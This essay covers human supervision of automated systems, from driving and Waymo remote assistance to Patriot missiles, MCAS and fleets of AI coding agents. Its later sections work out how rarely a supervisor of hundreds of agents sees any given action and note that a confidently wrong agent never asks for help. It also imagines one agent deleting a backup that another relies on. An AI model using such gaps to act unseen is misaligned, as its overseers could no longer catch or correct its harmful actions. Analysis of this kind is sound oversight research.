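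People who had worked with full automation decided more slowly after the failure than people who had worked by hand. They noticed basic facts about as well but were worse at explaining what these meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris think this was because the participants had been following decisions passively instead of making them. Situation awareness is psychologists' term for understanding what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor who has lost it needs extra time in the second stage of an intervention.

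Supervisors also lose skill. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how this happens, mostly with examples from industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, then leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails, which tends to happen in unusual and difficult conditions. An operator who has spent months watching is out of practice by then. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

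A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, yet asks a person to check its work. If the controller uses more information than the person can, or decides faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

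*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) analysed the results of 18 experiments. As machines took over more of a task, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The analysis relied mainly on whether each result was statistically significant, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

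### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

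| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
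| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

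The operator's intervention failed at the first stage because she spent nearly all the available time looking at her phone. She needed only about a second to look up, recognise the danger and start steering, which is faster than most drivers in the take-over studies, but by then the steering had no time to take effect.

The driving system detected the woman early but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

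When the system finally recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because the system was prone to false alarms and might otherwise brake violently for no reason. During that second the car relied on the operator, but it didn't alert her until the delay was over. The system also limited how hard it could brake. If braking within that limit couldn't prevent a crash, it would not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

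The car was coming out of a bend when the system first detected the woman, and drivers on a bend don't usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped in time by starting to brake hard within 1.9 seconds of that point.

That deadline is stricter than necessary because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop. At about 20 metres a second, the car needed some 22 metres to brake, which left 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to start braking. In the studies Zhang and colleagues collected where the driver's job was to monitor the road, the average take-over time was 2.14 seconds. A typical attentive operator would therefore probably have stopped the car in time, with about half a second to spare. A slower operator could still have reduced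 the impact speed.

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Choosing to watch television is different from missing a gauge while busy with other assigned work, as Parasuraman's participants did. In both cases, though, the machine usually manages without help, so looking away rarely causes harm.

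Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed.

### Alarms, manual practice and partial automation

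With an alarm, the machine carries out the first stage of the intervention. In studies that compared drivers who received a request to take over with drivers who didn't, those who received one responded 0.58 seconds sooner. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though only a handful of studies made that comparison.

An alarm only helps if the machine recognises the danger early enough, which is difficult, as the Tempe crash shows. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had switched these off while its own system was driving, partly because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other. In a later simulation by Volvo, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake by itself 1.4 seconds before impact.

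A driver who took the typical 2.25 seconds to react in an urgent situation would have started braking a quarter of a second before impact, with little effect. The automatic brakes alone would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her path, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Even so, when so little time is left, it makes more sense for the machine to brake than to warn someone. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on.

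Another remedy is to have people occasionally do the task by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a flight simulation like the earlier one. Participants who got the engine task back for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment caught significantly more failures once the automation resumed, while those who never got it back did not improve. The experiment lasted only three half-hour sessions, so it can't show how often a supervisor would need such practice over months of work.

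Designers can also leave part of the decision to the person permanently. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people kept more situation awareness when the expert system did only part of the job. Onnasch and colleagues' results suggest letting the machine gather and analyse information but leaving the choice of action to the person. This gives up some of the gain in routine performance that made the automation attractive.

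Finally, a company can supervise the operators themselves. Uber brought back the second operator after the crash and began monitoring operators' attentiveness while they worked. The NTSB said only that this "begins to address" the earlier failings, and did not measure the effect.

### Interrupting an AI agent

Users of coding agents risk much less from a moment's inattention than the operator of a test car does, because they can undo most mistakes. They can also choose how to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how that choice changes as people gain experience with Claude Code.

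| | New users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. New users in the first row had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and those in the second row around 10. The auto-approval figure for experienced users is for people who had completed about 750 sessions.

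Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less often.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable description, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the rate of interruption nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91 turns in 100 run uninterrupted.

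Even the rise in interruptions may not mean more supervision per action. Suppose a new user's turn averages 5 actions and an experienced user's averages 15. In 100 turns, the new user interrupts 5 times in 500 actions, or once per 100 actions. The experienced user interrupts 9 times in 1,500 actions, or 0.6 times per 100, and also approves a smaller share of actions beforehand. These turn lengths are invented, and Anthropic does not report interruptions per action, so its figures can't show whether supervision per action rose or fell.

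The reasons for interrupting don't show how often users prevented damage either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but many were probably ordinary guidance. An AI model sorted the reasons into groups, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations because of privacy rules.

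Anthropic mentions other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing that setting. There may also be a selection effect, since people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Judging whether experienced users supervise better requires knowing how many harmful actions they miss. Anthropic's later experiment with planted commands measured this for approval prompts. In a similar test of live supervision, the agent would start doing something harmful partway through a long turn, and researchers would count how many users stopped it in time.

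Supervisors are also most likely to miss something during long turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a scrolling log for 45 minutes, and Mackworth's volunteers were already missing signals after half an hour.

The agent can help by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions alert the user like an alarm, but the agent also waits for an answer. Like an alarm, this can fail when it is needed, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop to ask.

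Anthropic argues that supervisors need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it benefits if people accept this argument. Its evidence on approval prompts supports the claim about requiring approval. Effective intervention also depends on having enough time, and a stop button is little help if the agent finishes before the user understands what it is doing. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review, so programmers' habits may not suit medicine or finance.

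### Live, after the fact and in advance

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification by Baum and Laux that groups supervision of machines by when it happens. In synchronous supervision, a person watches live and can intervene at once. In asynchronous supervision, they review logs or samples afterwards. In anticipatory supervision, they set limits on what the machine may do before it runs or between runs.

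Reviewing a machine's actions afterwards removes the time pressure, but it can only prevent future harm, and only if someone uses the findings to change the system. An employee who reads the server agent's log on Friday is too late to stop Tuesday's deletion, but can restore the folder from a backup and change the agent's permissions to prevent another.

Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who did this kind of review for three months. A statistics course had given its 159 students an AI assistant to help with exercises. Each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and commented on how it should have behaved. The 2,493 interactions were far too many for the tutors to watch live.

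The tutors found the workload manageable but repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. During the course the comments mostly made none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first and the researchers used them to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week. If a tutor spotted a mistake in the first week, the last stage of the intervention therefore took about two months.

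In the same week, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface. The tutors liked its filter for choosing which conversations to read and its page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They could now also send messages to students, who could not reply. The work still felt repetitive, and the tutors remained unsure whether it had any effect. Only eight tutors took part, and they used the new interface for about three weeks, so the results are weak evidence about other workplaces. The study looked at how the work felt, so it can't show whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

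Faas and colleagues think that live supervision is tedious because the supervisor waits for something to happen, and that after-the-fact supervision is tedious because the reviewer reads the same sort of thing over and over. They suspect that setting limits in advance is more varied work, but nobody has yet tested this.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One tutor realised that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. A better interface could show tutors where they disagree, but the people running the course had to decide how the assistant should behave, preferably before the students started using it.

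## One person supervising many machines

Someone who supervises one reliable machine spends most of the time waiting, so it is tempting to give them more machines. How many they can handle depends on how long each machine runs acceptably without attention and how long each intervention takes.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

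fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine runs for 9 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of service, the fan-out is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10. While the first machine runs, the supervisor serves the other nine for a minute each and returns to the first just as it needs service again.

Longer neglect times do not always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that travels in the direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops. With a camera, it could steer around such obstacles and run for longer. Moving at half the speed would also make it run for longer, but it would do less work. A more advanced robot might accept instructions written in formal logic and work alone for an hour. If those instructions took 20 minutes to write, its fan-out would be only 4.

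The formula also leaves out some practical limits. In a search for two targets, a third robot adds nothing, and robots that all start in the same corner get in each other's way. The person has to remember what each robot is doing, so interaction takes longer as robots are added. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly, for instance by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving.

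### Waiting for the supervisor

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting for its operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each request in the earlier example waits 2 minutes, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Even a perfectly attentive operator can't avoid queues. The schedule for ten machines works only if they need help exactly a minute apart. If all ten need it at once, the last one waits 9 minutes and the average wait is 4.5 minutes.

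Requests usually come between these extremes. In the table, running times and service times vary randomly, with averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute. Both follow exponential distributions, a standard assumption in queueing theory. The table is also based on the assumption that the supervisor notices every request immediately and takes them in order.

| Machines | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait per request |
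| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5 minutes 18 seconds |

With ten machines, the supervisor is idle 17% of the time, yet requests still wait 2 minutes on average because they arrive unevenly. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, that would limit the supervisor to seven machines.

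Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as setting an upper limit on the number of vehicles, but that limit can be too low when machines wait in a queue. The formula counts waiting as time the supervisor spends. Yet if a supervisor has four machines that each run for 9 minutes, wait for 2 and need 1 minute of service, the supervisor is busy only a third of the time. The wait would also shrink with fewer machines, to 21 seconds in the table. The formula makes more sense when machines wait because nobody has noticed them, since that can happen even when the supervisor has time to spare.

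### Four drones and one operator

In earlier simulations, operators managed from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending largely on how automated the aircraft were. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to know what caused the waiting. They asked 12 people, most of them pilots or military personnel, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did one 30-minute session with 7 such events and another with 13.

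Problems that operators had not noticed caused by far the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds. Operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area. Working out and sending solutions took 82 seconds on average, and queues added 35. Including the waits lowered the calculated fan-out for the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four levels of computer support operators had.

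The 36% reduction occurred at the highest level, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. At the next level down, the computer pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators at this level kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each level, so the comparison between levels is weak. Unnoticed problems were the largest source of delay in both the quieter and the busier sessions.

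One remedy is for each machine to detect its own problems and alert the supervisor. The supervisor then doesn't have to watch every machine and can handle many more of them.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

Robotaxi companies, which carry paying passengers in driverless cars, use this remedy on public roads. They employ staff in distant offices, and it matters whether those staff drive the cars or send them advice.

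In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. The car needs almost constant attention, so its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is about 1. In remote assistance, the car sends a question and a person answers it, while the car's own system keeps control. One person can help many cars this way if each car sends questions only occasionally.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to reach safety by itself, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Tesla replied that its staff can drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), but only as a last resort.

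The robotaxi company Waymo says that its staff do not drive cars remotely or watch them continuously. When a car requests help, the next available person with the right training answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. The car can reject the advice, and it resolves most of its requests itself before anyone answers. Sharing staff helps with random bursts of requests, because no car has to wait for a difficult case to finish while another person is free.

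On 17 February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person. The number of cars on the road per person was presumably lower, because some were parked or charging, but Waymo keeps its exact staffing ratios confidential. By October the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), but the number of staff may have grown too.

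By the fan-out formula, one person can supervise 43 cars only if the neglect time is at least 42 times the interaction time. If a request takes 30 seconds of someone's attention, each car must run for at least 21 minutes between requests. Outsiders can't check this against real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and argues that their refusal casts doubt on how autonomous the cars are.

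Waymo's own figures imply a limit on how much help its cars receive. With 70 people on duty around the clock, the staff provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make about 400,000 trips in that time. Even if the staff never paused, they could spend an average of only 1 minute 46 seconds on each trip, so they can't be driving the cars most of the way. A few seconds of advice may still determine whether a trip is safe.

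### When every car asks at once

When many machines need help for the same reason, their requests can arrive faster than people can answer them. This happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the spike in requests created a backlog, and delayed answers added to the congestion.

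A shared pool of staff gives little protection against a spike like this. If 700 cars each sent a question at the same time and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people would need 5 minutes to clear the queue. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has not said how many cars were waiting.

Some of the stopped robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed out that staff might have to free certain cars before others could move, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The fan-out formula also assumes that the machines are independent.

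Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, considered the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo directed its fleet to pull over during the blackout and later updated the software so that cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The update should reduce the number of questions but leaves more of the judgment to the car. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary, which keeps the human check but reduces the service.

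### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote staff have to answer a machine's questions correctly as well as quickly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required traffic in both directions to stop. The car stopped, then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

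According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the automated car drove past the school bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed. The investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

The car correctly stopped, and its uncertainty about whether to continue was justified, but the human's answer led it to break the law. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car may well be able to reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist it can detect, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question it referred to a human because it could not resolve it.

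Markey's office also suggested that the staff member may have lacked a US driving licence or seen outdated images. Both seem unlikely. The person was in Michigan, and Waymo says the remote staff with foreign licences are the half who work in the Philippines. The typical one-way delay from its American offices is about 0.15 seconds, and the bus was standing still with its signals on. A poor view or a hasty look could also explain the mistake. Waymo evaluates its staff on handling time as well as correctness, and shorter handling times let each person serve more cars, but nothing published so far shows that this person was rushed.

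Some school-bus violations stem from the car's software rather than from remote staff. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix a software fault that led cars to slow or stop for a school bus and then proceed (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). The Austin school district reported further incidents after the recall, including one on 14 January. Another occurred on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). Investigators have not said whether remote staff played any part in those two. If the software wrongly determines that the car may pass a bus, nothing triggers a request for help, and staff who don't watch the cars won't notice the mistake in time.

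### Fleets of AI agents

Starting another AI agent is far easier than buying another car, so agents can easily outnumber the people available to supervise them. If an agent works alone for 45 minutes, about as long as the longest Claude Code turns, and a person needs 5 minutes to review the result and give new instructions, the fan-out is 10.

Longer runs do not necessarily raise the fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, because they usually produce more work to check. Suppose reviewing a run takes a tenth as long as the run. A 45-minute run then needs 4.5 minutes of review and a 10-hour run needs an hour, so the fan-out is 11 in both cases. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

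Published figures on how long agents can work differ from neglect times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and its headline figure is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Someone who left the agent alone with such tasks should therefore expect about half to fail.

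In a very large fleet, a supervisor can see only a tiny part of what happens. If a company runs 30,000 agents at once and has 100 supervisors on each shift, each supervisor is responsible for 300 agents. If every agent takes one action every 10 seconds, each supervisor's agents take 30 actions a second, or 864,000 in an eight-hour shift.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took about 16 seconds to judge an action from a short description. At that speed, a supervisor who did nothing else all shift could check about 1,800 actions, or one in every 480. If they chose actions at random, they would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurred 500 times during the shift, and a 0.2% chance of seeing a harmful action that occurred once.

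To do better, the supervisor needs software to flag suspicious actions, and will probably never see the ones the software misses. Agents that share a model or an online service can also fail at the same time, and their supervisors may then have a queue like the one in San Francisco.

Agents can interfere with each other too. One agent might delete an old backup because another is making a new one, and then the new backup might fail. Each agent's log would look reasonable to someone who checked it separately, but the company would have no backup.

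## Authority exercised through design

A supervisor with 300 agents can't check most of what they do, so people have to build much of their control over a large fleet into the machines beforehand. Designers decide which actions a machine can take, what it senses, which readings make it act, what it does if nobody responds, and whose input prevails when inputs conflict.

Designers must make all of these choices for the agent on the company's server. Its account may have permission to move and delete files but not to send email. It can see when someone last opened a folder, but not whether the company is being sued. It selects a folder for deletion once nobody has opened it for two years, and deletes it unless someone objects within 60 seconds. An employee can override the two-year rule by marking the folder "keep".

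### From a judgement to a deletion

Suppose the head of the office tells a meeting that the company shouldn't pay to store things nobody needs. Everyone understands that she doesn't mean signed contracts, and would recognise other exceptions if they came up.

A designer turns her remark into a requirement that the agent delete folders no longer in use. Whether a folder is in use is easier to check than whether it is needed, but people need some things they rarely use, such as an insurance policy.

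The agent can't directly observe whether the folder is in use, so the designer picks a threshold of 730 days since anyone opened it. This test can miss someone who relies on a printed copy, which leaves no date on the server. The code also doesn't record why the designer chose that number. Two years was a guess, but a programmer who reads the code later sees only "730" and may assume that somebody worked it out.

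Then a former client sues the company. The only signed copy of the contract is in "old_projects", which nobody has opened for 731 days, and the agent deletes the folder. Every part of the system worked as specified. The head of the office would have kept the folder if anyone had asked her that morning, but the design made deletion depend on when the folder was last opened instead of on her judgement.

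A longer threshold would save this contract, but it would also keep more rubbish, and the agent could still delete an even older document. Changing the default helps more, because if the agent moves each folder to a holding area for 90 days before deleting it, people have time to notice an exception the designer never thought of.

### The policy loop and the firing loop

Sean Welsh applied a similar distinction to weapons in a 2016 article for The Conversation. In what he calls the policy loop, people write the rules that define what a weapon may attack. In the firing loop, the weapon carries out those rules by selecting and engaging targets. The phrases "in", "on" and "out of the loop" usually describe only the firing loop.

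Anti-tank mines have people in the policy loop, where targeting rules are made, but not in the firing loop, because nobody can call off the explosion. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can have a person on the firing loop who can press an abort button before it fires. Welsh would like people in both loops wherever there is time. He accepts exceptions for the firing loop but wants a ban on weapons that make their own targeting rules without human review.

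The policy loop exists only if someone reviews the results and revises the rules. The company closes the loop when it learns about the lost contract and changes the agent's default. An army that lays a minefield and leaves may never find out what the mines destroyed, and so may have no basis for revising its rules.

Rules also determine which questions reach the person in the firing loop and in what form. Two accidents in 2003 show how much this can matter.

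### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, apparently coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and, with about a minute to decide, fired.

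The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the symbol to the criteria programmed into Patriot's computer, which identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the query. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

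The computer had classified the aircraft as an approaching missile, so the crew had to decide whether to defend themselves rather than whether the classification was correct. Given that classification, firing was reasonable. US Central Command concluded that they acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

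The system also treated a missing reply to its identification query as a sign of an enemy. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder, the device that sends the reply, had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Pilots had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure.

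The board listed the classification criteria as one of eight contributory factors, so better criteria might not have been the only way to prevent the accident. For instance, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used.

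Even narrow criteria would have had to work with far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. Those two shootdowns were 18% of its 11 engagements. When friends outnumber enemies by thousands to one, a tiny error rate per flight can produce a high error rate per shot. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

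*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a psychologist who later reviewed the shootdowns for the US Army, traces part of the mismatch to an older weapon. Hawley describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Welsh calls Patriot a human-in-the-loop system, but that is true only of the first mode. An engineer from the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The designers reused rules that made sense at that altitude, but Patriot operates lower down, where there is much more to confuse with a missile.

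After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted to check each target before firing, so they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When the system next reported a ballistic missile, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would engage the track at once. His order therefore had the effect of an order to fire, and an interceptor hit the F/A-18.

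Accounts differ on what the operators mistook for a missile. Hawley attributes the track on their screens to electromagnetic interference and thinks the interceptor locked on to the nearby jet because there was no missile to hit. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet itself for a missile.

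The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software and displays as well as training. This recommendation addresses the firing loop, while the British criticism of the criteria addresses the policy loop. Neither change would be enough alone, because an operator with more control still needs information that could show the classification to be wrong, and a friendly aircraft can still occasionally meet tighter criteria. Hawley reports that the Army now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications, although he considers the training too short.

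### Flight limits at Airbus and Boeing

Airliner designers must also decide whether the pilot or the computer has final authority near the limits of safe flight. Airbus and Boeing have made different choices in their fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces.

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or loading the aircraft with more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, to prevent a stall. Even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft will not exceed the load and angle-of-attack limits.

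Boeing's limits on the 777 are soft. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder.

With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull back fully at once, without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling. The argument for soft limits is that the structure has a safety margin, and a pilot about to hit the ground would rather damage the aircraft than crash.

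A rough calculation shows what the extra force could gain. An aircraft pulling out of a dive at speed v follows a curve of radius r, where n is the load as a multiple of gravity and g is 9.81 m/s²:

r = v² / ((n − 1) × g)

An aircraft that pulls out of a dive of angle θ along a circular arc of radius r loses a height of r × (1 − cos θ). At 150 metres a second in a 30-degree dive, it loses about 205 metres at a load factor of 2.5 and about 154 metres at a load factor of 3. A pilot who exceeds a limit of 2.5 by pulling to 3 therefore saves about 50 metres of height, if the wing doesn't stall and the structure holds.

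Accident data, rather than views about who deserves authority, would show whether pilots need those 50 metres more often than they would pull too hard without a limit. This is hard to tell from the two companies' safety records, because their aircraft and the airlines that fly them differ in many other ways.

Hard limits also depend on good data. When an Airbus's computers lose reliable sensor data, they switch to modes with fewer protections. This makes sense, since enforcing a limit based on false data could be dangerous. But it also means that the limits may disappear during an emergency, when pilots have the most to deal with, so pilots have to know which mode they are in.

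### MCAS on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the angle of attack got too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

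MCAS took its reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could counter MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it would start again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction led to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157, and authorities grounded the aircraft model, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

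On both flights, MCAS did what its designers had specified. Indonesian investigators said in their official report, quoted by The Independent, that MCAS needed a redundant, fail-safe design, and that the pilots had trouble diagnosing the problem because neither the manuals nor the training mentioned MCAS. The pilots could see the nose going down and the trim wheel turning, but they didn't know that the plane had a program designed to do this.

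AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing's safety analysis followed US government guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. Boeing relied partly on this assumption when it rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The Lion Air pilots took longer to respond, and the investigators concluded that the assumption was wrong when MCAS activated repeatedly.

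The safety rating was supported by a number based on a judgement that competent pilots would cope. The rating no longer showed that, while other alarms were sounding, pilots would have to recognise a system nobody had told them about.

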